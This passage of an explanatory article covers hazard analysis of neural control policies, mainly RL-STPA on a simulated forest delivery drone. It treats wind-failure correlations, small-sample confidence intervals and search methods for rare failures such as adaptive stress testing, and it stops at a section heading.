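# Linking a neural policy's unsafe actions to environmental conditions by statistical correlation

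## What does it mean to explain unsafe actions without reading the network?

A neural policy is a neural network that controls a system by using what the system observes to choose what it does next. Such policies fly drones, steer cars and move robot arms, and a language model that operates software on a user's behalf is one too. When a policy acts unsafely, engineers can't find out why by reading the network, because nobody can fully read the computation inside a trained network. Safety analysts therefore often run the policy many times, in a simulator or in the world, record the conditions of each run (wind, light, obstacles, the wording of an instruction) and look for conditions that correlate with unsafe actions.

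This approach yields a correlation, which is easy to over-interpret. An analyst who reports that a drone "fails in wind" could mean at least three different things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

### How training produces a policy

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) tests a method of hazard analysis for learned policies on a simulated drone that must deliver parcels in a forest without hitting trees. The drone is a small quadcopter with a laser rangefinder (LiDAR), satellite positioning and motion sensors. It may fly at up to 15 metres per second, must stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle and must set its parcel down within half a metre of the target. At every time step, the policy receives the sensor readings and returns a command.

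The policy came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. After each action the simulator returns a number, the reward. The designers choose the formula for it, for example so that progress towards the target raises the reward and a near miss lowers it. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Senczyszyn and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as one now. Their algorithm trains two networks together. The actor picks the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm shifts the actor's weights (the numbers that fix how strongly one unit of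 the network acts on the next) so that the action becomes likelier in similar situations. When it turns out worse, the shift goes the other way. This went on for 20 million time steps.

Imitation learning is another way to train a policy. A human pilot flies the route, engineers record the sensor readings and the pilot's commands, and training adjusts the network's weights until its commands match the pilot's as closely as possible.

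With either method, the designers write a reward formula or collect flights, but they don't write a rule for avoiding trees. That rule, if it can be called a rule, forms in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, makes the same point: "We specify how models learn, not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### Why a network is harder to read than a program

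A hand-written controller for the same drone might contain a line such as "if the nearest obstacle is closer than two metres, turn away from it". An analyst can read that line and ask whether two metres is enough in a crosswind. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a widely used method for finding hazards, divides a controller into two parts. The process model is the controller's stored picture of what it controls, and the control algorithm is the procedure that turns this picture into commands.

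Their example of an automatic aircraft brake shows why the division is useful. The brake should engage after touchdown. But during a skid, an anti-skid function pulses the brakes, and the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero. The controller then registers the aircraft as stopped and sends no brake command, while the aircraft is still rolling. An analyst can trace this from the sensor reading to the stored value to the missing command, and identify which step to repair. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson and Thomas also recount, was similar. Sensors on the landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and the software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. No component had broken, and the fault was in the requirements, which omitted the false signals.

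Large hand-written programs can be hard to follow, but they have named variables and rules that somebody chose for a reason. A trained network has neither. Anyone with the file can print every weight of the drone's policy, but none of the numbers is labelled "distance to tree". Knowing how the network was made doesn't help much either. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* that designers know the architecture, the algorithm and the training data but still generally cannot predict the resulting behaviour.

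Neural policies are hard to interpret partly because they are not divided into modules with known functions. Engineers of a conventional drone build navigation, stability control and obstacle avoidance separately and verify each on its own, whereas reinforcement learning trains one mapping from observations to actions. The units of a network are also hard to treat as named variables, because many respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Researchers generally do not know the features in advance, so they have to estimate them from the network's activity or its weights. They also cannot identify a network's computation from its behaviour alone, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two networks with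 identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations.

Researchers disagree about how hard neural networks are to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its own evidence. One unit in an early image model fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata thinks it responds to the pointed, V-shaped contour they share, though the mixture had looked arbitrary. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that nearly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, does not think this changes the overall picture. According to Hindustan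 Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, his reason is that making sense of some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding, since a neuron that looks harmless can play a different part in combination with others.

That objection also applies to the drone. An analyst who found a neuron for "tree on the left" would still not know how its activity combines with that of all the other neurons to produce a turn too weak to clear the trunk.

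### Losses, hazards and unsafe actions

Hazard analysis has exact terms for what happens outside the network, and they apply to a neural policy as well as to a brake controller.

For Leveson and Thomas, a loss involves something that matters to the system's stakeholders. Senczyszyn and colleagues list the losses for the delivery drone as death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and failure of the mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Flying within 0.25 metres of a tree is a hazard, but strong wind is not, because it is part of the surroundings and designers cannot prevent it.

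A hazard does not always lead to a loss. In still air, the simulated drone got past a single tree in all 20 runs, but it came closer to it than the 0.25-metre limit. An analyst who counted only failed passages would have found no failures. Analysts therefore need to define "failure" before they look for conditions that correlate with it, because a condition may well correlate with close passes but not with crashes.

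An unsafe action (in STPA, an unsafe control action) is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context, again assuming the worst-case environment. A hard left turn, for example, is unsafe with a trunk on the left but harmless over a meadow. Leaving an action out can also be unsafe, as when the drone fails to turn with a tree ahead. The drone may also swerve when there is no tree and not recover from the manoeuvre, or it may turn too late, turn too weakly, or stop turning too soon.

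A loss scenario describes the causal factors behind the unsafe action and the hazard. "In a strong crosswind the drone turned too weakly, drifted into the trunk and broke a rotor" is the beginning of one. To finish it, the analyst must explain why the turn was too weak. The handbook lists four possible causes: a physical failure of the controller, an unsafe command from another controller, an inadequate control algorithm or an inadequate process model. With a neural policy, the analyst can still check the hardware, the incoming commands and the sensor readings. But the control algorithm and the process model, if the network has anything that fits those terms, are somewhere in the weights. Analysts try to fill this gap in the explanation with correlations.

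An environmental condition is any describable fact about the surroundings of a run, such as the wind speed or the number of trees. A condition correlates with failure when the two are statistically dependent. In the simplest case, the failure rate with the condition differs from the rate without it. The drone passed the obstacle in every run in still air and at a wind speed of 2.25 metres per second, but it failed in 5% of runs at 4.5 metres per second, 45% at 9 and 60% at 18.

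With 20 runs per setting, differences in failures between settings could be due to chance. Nine runs failed at 9 metres per second and none in still air. If wind made no difference, all nine failures would fall in the windy half of those 40 runs about once in 1,600 tries. The evidence on trees is much weaker. In still air, replacing the single tree with a cluster of three lowered success to 90%, which is two failures in 20 runs. If the number of trees made no difference, both failures would fall in the cluster half about one time in four.

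### Three claims about wind and crashes

"The drone fails in wind" can stand for any of these:

1. Correlation: runs with strong wind fail more often than runs without it.
2. Causation: changing the wind, and nothing else, changes the failure rate.
3. Mechanism: the network turns the effects of wind into a bad command by a particular internal process.

Flight records are enough to find the correlation. Suppose a delivery company logs every flight of the drone and finds that flights fail more often on windy days. It can ground the drone when the forecast is bad, and will probably avoid some crashes. But wind often comes with rain, which can disturb a laser rangefinder. If rain causes all the failures, the correlation with wind is still real, and it remains useful for prediction as long as wind and rain keep arriving together. It would overstate the risk on a dry, windy day.

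Supporting the causal claim requires an intervention, which means setting the wind deliberately while keeping everything else the same. This is easy in a simulator. Senczyszyn and colleagues flew the simulated drone past the same single tree with and without wind. Although they call the method's findings "correlations", their figures support the causal claim for the simulated drone. They don't show whether real wind affects a real drone in the same way.

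Observation alone can miss the difference. Déletang and colleagues trained two agents to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. They first observed the agents in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side the reward was on, and both agents went to the correct end about 99% of the time. Then the researchers randomly switched the reward's position without changing the floor. One agent still found the reward in more than 99% of runs, but the other found it in only about half because it had been following the floor. In the first set of runs, the reward's position correlated with the choice of direction almost equally well for both agents, even though it guided only one of them.

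Even so, the result doesn't show how the second agent's network gets from grass to a turn. The word "mechanistic" can mislead here because it has two senses. Déletang and colleagues use it for simple causal hypotheses, such as a preference for green apples over red ones, and deliberately leave out the neural workings. Barez and colleagues reserve it for work that both examines a network's internals and intervenes on them. A wind experiment intervenes only on the weather, so it can establish causation but can't support a claim about mechanism in this narrower sense.

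The drone shows why that matters. Its equipment list includes no wind sensor, so wind can reach the network only through what it does to the drone's position and motion. One possible story is that the network learned a turn that suits still air and issues the same turn in wind, which then carries the drone into the tree. In that case nothing inside the network responds to wind at all. Another is that the drone leans to hold its position against the wind, and the network processes the lean as it would a turn already under way, so that its next command comes out too weak. Both stories predict more crashes in wind. (Neither fits perfectly: at 9 metres per second the simulated drone's avoidance was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong.)

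The two explanations predict different turns when a badly balanced parcel tilts the drone in still air. If the lean is to blame, those turns should also be weak. If the drone simply repeats its usual still-air turn, the tilt alone should not weaken the command. A test flight with such a parcel could therefore count against one explanation without anyone examining the inside of the network. It could not prove the other, since many different computations would pass the test. To do that, an analyst would have to find the activity inside the network that tracks the lean, change it while keeping the sensor readings the same, and see whether the turn changes.

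Analysts often cannot explain an unsafe action by reading the network's activity. They may have no access to it, and when they do, reading it is slow and may uncover only one of several processes that together produce the behaviour. Test flights and logs are much easier to obtain. Analysts who rely on them start from a correlation and have to judge how much they can infer about the mechanism.

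## How does a hazard analysis use correlations when the controller cannot be read?

Hazard analysts developed their methods for controllers whose logic they could look up. STPA, which supplied the terms loss, hazard and unsafe control action, depends on that logic most heavily in the search for loss scenarios. Senczyszyn and colleagues keep much of STPA but use correlations at that point, and they call the result RL-STPA. (The similarly named *STPA-RL* (2024) describes a different method, in which a reinforcement-learning agent searches for loss scenarios in a conventional system.)

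### How STPA gets from a loss to a cause

Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas object that the estimates depend on failures being random, which software failures are not, and that accidents also happen when every component meets its specification. STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts look for commands that could lead to a hazard, and then for reasons a controller might give them.

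The analysis first lists losses and hazards, then restates each hazard as a constraint. For the delivery drone, the hazard of coming too close to an obstacle becomes the constraint that it must stay at least 0.25 metres away. Another constraint is that if the drone does come closer, something must detect the violation and prevent a collision.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running down and feedback running up. In the handbook's aircraft example, the flight crew can arm an automatic brake controller or switch it off, the controller operates the hydraulic brakes, and signals such as wheel speed return as feedback. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a fault, such as a controller that must issue commands without the necessary feedback.

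The analysts then take each command in the diagram and look for contexts in which it would be unsafe

- to leave it out,
- to give it,
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Leveson and Thomas regard this list as complete. It treats a command of the wrong strength or direction as a case of giving an unsafe command, such as uneven braking on landing that pulls the aircraft to one side.

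The analysts then look for loss scenarios by working backwards from each unsafe action. For example, the automatic brake may not engage after landing because the controller has not received the touchdown signal and still registers the aircraft as airborne. That can happen when the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway and turn too slowly, when a filter delays the wheel-speed signal, or when a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground. The analysts identified the environmental conditions in this example, wet runways and crosswinds, by tracing the controller's braking rule back to the signals it uses, so they did not need to count failed landings.

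This step depends heavily on knowing the controller. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) has the analyst take an unsafe command and an input that correctly described the situation, and ask why the controller would make that decision. Thomas suggests looking at the controller's responsibilities, its decision rules, its stored picture of the process, how it updates that picture, its current mode and any other inputs it received. For a hand-written brake controller, the analyst can look all of these up in the specification or the code. For the drone's policy, the analyst can look up only the other inputs, which are in the log. The reward formula can stand in for the responsibilities, although it specifies only what training rewarded, not what the network learned to do.

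In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), practitioners who considered STPA for machine-learning products found it hard to draw a control structure for a model and to know where to stop looking for causal scenarios.

One option is to guard the network's output without explaining the network. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, analysed a planned flight test in which a neural-network autopilot steers an aircraft into formation with a piloted leader. They placed many of their safety requirements on a separate monitor. If a command would bring the aircraft too close to the leader or take it out of the approved airspace, the monitor replaces it with the nearest safe command. The monitor works whatever the reason for the bad command, but only for hazards that designers can write as formulas over quantities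 it receives. It also does not predict the conditions in which the network will need correcting.

### What RL-STPA does instead

Analysts can start STPA before anyone has built the system. RL-STPA needs a trained policy, because its evidence comes from test runs.

Senczyszyn and colleagues replace the control structure with mission phases. They used the paths of successful missions to identify three subtasks for the drone: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Training covers the whole mission, but the analysts can test each phase separately. Their published results concern obstacle avoidance. The drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree, with the target on the far side, and must reach the same distance beyond the tree.

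For this phase they also defined a separate score:

penalty = −5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25

where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres, as the laser rangefinder measures it. The penalty is zero at the permitted minimum of 0.25 metres, −2.5 at half that distance and −5 on contact. It therefore registers near misses, which a success rate does not, but the study reports only success rates.

When analysts test a phase in isolation, they choose the state in which it begins, but on a full mission the drone may reach the tree faster or at a different angle. They could also miss a failure that begins in one phase and ends in the next.

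The analysts then look for unsafe actions in each phase. For obstacle avoidance they list avoiding too late, avoiding too weakly, not avoiding at all, and avoiding when there is no obstacle. This list is less exact than its counterpart in STPA because "avoid the obstacle" is the analysts' description of a stretch of flight, not a command that the network issues. The list omits avoiding a real obstacle too strongly, although the drone did so at 9 metres per second. The analysts also cannot tell from a flight path whether a turn was too weak from the start or whether the network corrected the turn for wind and the wind still overpowered it. A log of the network's commands would help to separate these two cases, and keeping one does not require interpreting the weights.

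At this point an STPA analyst would turn to the controller's decision rules. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully interpret the policy's decisions, but write that "we can identify statistical correlations between environmental conditions and unsafe behaviors". Their procedure is to look for common patterns in the failed flights, apply interpretability techniques to find critical decision points, and correlate the conditions with the loss scenarios. The drone study presents flight paths and success rates but no findings from an interpretability technique, so its explanation is based on the correlations and what the analysts can see in the paths.

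To obtain the correlations, they disturb the runs deliberately, on a grid of settings. The proposed grid includes

- noise in the sensors, a blocked field of view (up to 50%) and delayed sensor readings (up to five frames);
- noise in the actuators, the parts that carry out commands, and a lag of up to five time steps;
- wind of up to 40 miles per hour (about 18 metres per second), fog and moving obstacles.

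A full grid soon becomes unmanageable. Leaving out the moving obstacles, seven quantities at five levels each make 78,125 combinations, and 20 runs of each would come to more than 1.5 million. The drone study reports six settings: five wind speeds with a single tree, and a cluster of three trees in still air. (Some researchers use adaptive searches, which spend the runs where failures seem likely.)

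With so few settings, the choice of conditions matters a lot. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, derive theirs from physics. Their learned controller performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. For each physical limit, such as tyre grip, they ask how the manoeuvre could exceed it, which measurement would reveal this, which control decision would cause it and which condition would make that decision more likely. Road-vehicle standards call this a triggering condition. For grip, they chose the weather, which sets the friction of the road in their simulator. They also varied the time of day, which changes only the lighting, and how long the run continued after the manoeuvre. Neither should affect the outcome, so a correlation with either would point to a fault in the test. The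 drone study reports no such check.

Their controller is easier to analyse than the drone's policy because it follows a schedule of five phases with explicit thresholds for switching between them. The analysts can therefore name a late switch as a possible cause before they run anything.

### What 20 runs can show

The drone study's results for obstacle avoidance are below, with a 95% confidence interval for each success rate.

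| Obstacle | Wind (m/s) | Success rate | 95% interval, assuming 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 100% | 84–100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 100% | 84–100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 95% | 76–99% |
| One tree | 9 | 55% | 34–74% |
| One tree | 18 | 40% | 22–61% |
| Three trees | 0 | 90% | 70–97% |

The intervals assume 20 runs per setting, but Senczyszyn and colleagues state that number only for the two settings in still air and for the single tree in wind of 9 metres per second. For the other wind speeds, they give only percentages. Those percentages are consistent with 20 runs, and a rate of exactly 95% requires at least 20.

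A success rate from 20 runs estimates the rate that very many runs would give. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual textbook formula for the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing agents that operate computers, explains that this formula fails for extreme rates because the interval has no width at 0% or 100%. For the drone in a light breeze, the interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though 20 successes don't rule out failure.

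The Wilson interval, which the table uses, avoids this. It contains every true rate for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error worked out from the true rate in question and not from the observed one. For k successes in n runs, with z = 1.96, its ends are

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

The first term is the middle of the interval. It equals the success rate with about two successes and two failures added to the record, which pulls extreme results towards 50%.

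The intervals at 9 and 18 metres per second overlap from 34% to 61%, but overlap does not settle whether the two rates differ. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that reports Wilson intervals for robot trials, warns that intervals calculated separately for each rate do not test the difference between them. A direct comparison is no more conclusive here, because a gap of three or more successes between two sets of 20 runs would occur about half the time even if the two winds were equally dangerous. These runs do not establish that doubling the wind speed made a difference, though it would be surprising if it made none.

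*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, reports that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs of each policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By the same calculation, telling 55% from 40% takes about 173 runs at each wind speed.

The drop between wind speeds of 4.5 and 9 metres per second is much better supported. Ten runs failed at these two speeds, nine of them in the stronger wind. If the two speeds were equally dangerous, nine or more of the ten failures would occur in the stronger wind only about one time in 240. Because the experimenters set the wind speed, the drop is evidence that stronger wind caused the simulated drone to fail more often.

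All these calculations treat the trained network as fixed. Retraining the policy from different random starting weights would produce a different network, perhaps with a different tolerance for wind, and the intervals don't account for that variation.

### Is 4.5 metres per second a safe limit?

Analysts who use STPA turn each unsafe action into a requirement on the controller, such as a maximum delay between touchdown and braking. Engineers cannot write such a requirement into a trained network, so RL-STPA instead produces changes to the training and limits on the policy's operating conditions. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its original training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second and obstacles that do not vary in size.

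The evidence for that limit is one failure, probably in 20 runs, so the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 76%. Even 95% is not high for a drone that has to cross a forest. If each pass succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, a delivery past ten trees would succeed about 60% of the time. With the success rate per pass at the low or high end of its confidence interval, that figure would be about 7% or 91%.

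Even a record with no failures would not have helped much at this sample size. If n independent runs produce no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* gives this bound as 13.9% after 20 runs and 5.8% after 50. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

Even that holds only if the runs are independent. Physical runs from one session can resemble one another because they share a battery, a calibration or a day's weather. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) considers 300 runs in 15 sessions of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same session. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 103 independent runs and a bound of about 2.9%. Simulated runs take little effort and are easier to make independent, so there is less reason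 to stop at 20.

The wind speeds are also far apart. According to *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), the force of the wind on a drone grows roughly with the square of the relative wind speed, so doubling the wind means about four times the force on a hovering drone. The success rate falls from around 95% at 4.5 metres per second to around 55% at 9, and the runs don't show where in that range the drop occurs. A limit of 4.5 metres per second is the cautious choice, but gusts could easily exceed it. An operator would need to know whether the limit applies to the average wind or to the strongest gust.

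A limit on one condition also may not hold if the other conditions differ from those in the tests. Sensor noise and actuator lag are both in the proposed grid, but the study reports no runs that combine either with wind. Chandra Shekar and colleagues explain that analysts can test conditions one at a time if each affects the outcome independently, but need joint tests to find where the controller fails if the conditions interact. The team ran all 1,152 combinations of their six test parameters once each. The controller passed in 195 (16.9%), compared with a reported success rate of 90.11% under its training conditions.

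The 16.9% success rate is not the rate at which the controller would succeed on real roads. Two of the six parameters were the controller's own switching thresholds, which the testers moved away from their intended values, so some of the failures came from an altered controller. The overall rate also depends on which settings the testers included in the grid. A grid with more dry roads and fewer wet ones could have produced a quite different rate.

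A more basic problem is that the wind limit of 4.5 metres per second keeps the success rate high but does not keep the drone at a safe distance from trees. Even in still air, the drone flew too close to the single tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that this violated the minimum distance but did not lead to a loss scenario, and they still count these conditions as safe for deployment. That reasoning does not fit STPA, a worst-case method in which a hazard counts even when the run ends well. Without the number of close passes at each wind speed, we cannot tell whether any wind limit would prevent them.

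It would also be hard to apply. The mission takes place in a forest, where obstacles vary in size. The drone has no wind sensor, so someone would have to rely on a forecast or add a way to estimate the wind on board.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (2026) takes a stricter approach to operating limits. It defines a safe operating region as a set of scenarios in which the policy satisfies its safety constraints, and aims to provide a statistical guarantee that it does. Designers search for the policy and the region together, trying to make the region as large as possible while improving the policy's worst result inside it. The drone scenario with a single tree in still air would fall outside the region because the policy breaks the distance constraint there.

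### Causes that lie in training

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, raise an objection to any analysis that starts from failures in operation. They argue that such failures are normally enough to identify the root cause in a conventional system, but that in a learned one the cause may lie in the data, the network's architecture or the training process, which watching the finished system fail cannot fully reveal. Of the 31 papers they reviewed that apply STPA to learning systems, only two modelled the development process as well as operation, and none looked at anything smaller than a whole component.

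DeepSTPA extends the control structure to include the developers, whose actions can also be unsafe, and the individual layers of the network. It was applied to an automatic emergency brake whose policy came from reinforcement learning. Ordinary STPA can identify the policy's failure to send the right braking signal as an unsafe action. DeepSTPA adds possible sources of that failure. A developer may have left a secondary goal out of the reward formula or chosen unsuitable training settings. A layer that extracts features from the input may use too coarse a window and lose information. The network may also wrongly estimate how much reward an action will bring.

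This gives analysts more places to look, but it does not identify which cause is at work. Qi and colleagues do not show that any of these faults made a particular trained brake fail. They rate STPA as finding hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as finding them "comprehensively", but give no counts. They also rate DeepSTPA as more complex and time-consuming. The analysis by layers relies on what each type of layer is for, which designers know before training. It does not recover what a given layer has learned, so analysts still lack the decision rules they would normally consult in STPA.

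The drone study partly answers the objection, because it traces the failures back to training. It concludes that the policy had too little experience of wind and other disturbances, and that the reward formula did not enforce the minimum distance strictly enough. But the failure rates alone could not support this conclusion, which also relied on knowledge of how the policy was trained.

They then added training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million time steps, and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. In effect, this tests the suspected causes, since more practice in wind should help if lack of practice was to blame. The study leaves the results to future work for lack of space, so it has not yet shown that correlations found in this way lead to a safer policy.

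If the retrained policy performed better, any of three changes could explain the improvement: practice in wind, a different reward formula or millions of extra training steps. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to train one version with wind and the old reward, another with the new reward and no wind, and a third with only the extra steps, then test all of them in the same winds. They would also need more than 20 runs per version, because with 20, the success rate at 9 metres per second would have to rise from 55% to at least 90% for a standard exact test to distinguish the improvement from chance at the 5% level.

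## How are failures found and turned into a description of dangerous conditions?

The simulated drone failed in nearly half its runs at a wind speed of 9 metres per second, so a coarse grid of settings with 20 runs each produced plenty of failures to study. A policy that is close to deployment may fail only once in thousands or millions of runs, so analysts have to search for failures before they can identify what the failed runs have in common. The search also makes those common factors harder to identify, because it fills the records with unusual conditions in proportions that don't reflect ordinary use.

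### The cost of random testing

The simplest approach is to run the policy in conditions drawn at random, in the proportions in which they occur in service. The sample's failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate in service, but this approach can require an impractical number of runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company that decides one accident caused by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is good enough. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence that the accident rate is below one per 100 million miles requires about 300 million miles without an accident.

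They also tested policies that keep a simulated human figure standing. The median policy fell once in about 110,000 runs. Random testing would need more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more runs than the policy's entire training. They then compared 50 versions of the policy from different stages of training. Random testing produced no falls for 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36.

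Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one flight in ten comes within two metres of a tree, one in ten of those comes within one metre, and one in ten of those crashes. The crash rate is then one in 1,000, and analysts can estimate each factor from far fewer runs than they would need to observe crashes directly. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing self-driving systems, practitioners said that they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables remain a key difficulty. Subset simulation also needs a graded score, such as the distance to the tree. Uesato and colleagues rejected it because their runs recorded only whether the policy had failed.

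### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for failures. The policy under test stays fixed while a second learner controls its surroundings, for example by choosing gusts, a pedestrian's movements or sensor errors. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), one of the method's most notable applications was searching for the most likely flight paths that end in a mid-air collision when aircraft use a prototype collision-avoidance system.

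The reward determines which failures the search favours. In the version that Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe, the second learner receives

- log p(a) at each step of an unfinished run, where a is the disturbance it chose and p(a) is how probable that disturbance is in reality;
- 0 at the end of a run in which the policy fails;
- −α − βd at the end of a run without a failure, where α is a large penalty, d measures how far the policy was from failing, and β sets how much that distance counts.

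The sum of the log probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so the total reward for a failure is highest when the whole sequence of disturbances is as likely as possible. Suppose two sequences of gusts both crash the drone, one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other with a probability of 1 in a million. The total reward is −6.9 for the first and −13.8 for the second. A sequence of ordinary gusts that does not crash the drone may have a log probability close to zero, but it also receives a penalty of α, which is 10,000 in one of the published examples. Before any run has failed, the distance term helps the search by giving near misses a better score than wide ones.

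If the search succeeds, it finds the single most likely sequence that leads to failure. Even if that sequence is unlikely, the overall failure rate could still be high, because a million different sequences, each a little less likely, could add up. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search can also settle on a failure that is the most likely only among those nearby.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried adaptive stress testing on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The planner selects paths by a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them, so it is not a neural policy, but the search would run the same way on a neural network because it needs no access to the planner's workings. In the test, a car cuts in front of the truck while the search adds errors to the car's perceived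 position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never hit the car. After 1,000 training runs, the search caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs.

The 94.6% describes the search and is almost no guide to how often the truck would crash in service. The search had also settled on a single pattern of errors. A second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied. The errors that caused them were also far more likely. The average log-probability of a sequence was about −1,491, against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, even though adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failures.

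Adaptive stress testing can also produce collisions that no driver could have prevented. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that in the most common type of collision the car was not at fault, as when a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car. They changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken a set of formal rules for safe driving. In most of the collisions found with the new reward, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. They also tried rewarding failures that differed from earlier ones.

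Repeated scenarios inflate the count. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an evaluation in which only four of the 52 scenarios were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

### Using weaker policies, cheaper tests and common sense

Uesato and colleagues instead trained a network to estimate the probability that the policy will fail, given the starting conditions of a run. Training such a network normally requires many examples of failure, but a good policy rarely fails. They therefore used records of the same policy from earlier in its training, when it failed much more often. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

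For the standing figure, the median search took 33 runs instead of 110,000, or about 3,100 times fewer. For a simulated racing car, it took 5 instead of 1,000, and the median reduction across five policies was 198-fold. The speedup in time was smaller because the predictor also needs training. Including training, the search was about 61 times faster for the figure and 27 times faster for the car.

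These savings depend on the weaker policies failing in ways related to how the final policy fails. If the last stage of training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, analysts who follow the predictor will look in the wrong places. A simpler method, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, had a similar problem. It found no failures for one of the standing policies, although random testing showed that the policy could still fall.

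Analysts without training records can use a cheaper stand-in, such as a simulator for a real robot. Failures in the stand-in may not occur in the target system, so *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that corrects the stand-in's results with a small number of tests on the target. The method relies more on the stand-in where its results correlate with predictions for the target, and it spreads the tests over different kinds of scenario. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. In one driving task, the correlation in the dangerous scenarios was only about 0.15, and the stand-in helped little.

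*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) starts from the idea that a policy is more likely to fail where its task is harder, and that people can often tell where that is. For a policy balancing a pole on a cart, for instance, the hardest starts are those with the cart and pole already far from rest. The method, which needs neither a stand-in nor training records, tests the hardest region first and places each new test in one of the largest gaps between earlier ones, so that the tests also cover the rest of the range.

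| Task | Failures in 100,000 random runs | Average runs to first failure, random | Average runs to first failure, failure-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 226 | 492 | 63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 164 | 533 | 70 |
| Driving a weak car out of a valley | 56 | 2,177 | 444 |
| Walking (simulated humanoid) | 112 | 1,261 | 525 |

The method cut the number of runs by more than half in every task. But these policies fail much more often than the standing figure did, and the results don't show how well the method would work on failures that are a hundred times rarer. It also depends on the guess about difficulty. In the valley task, Lin and colleagues expected failures when the car starts at rest near the bottom, but the failures were some way up the slope. Another method, which looks for low rewards, needed only 96 runs there. On the pole task, where every successful run earns the same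 reward, it needed 2,341 runs and did worse than random testing.

### Describing what the failures have in common

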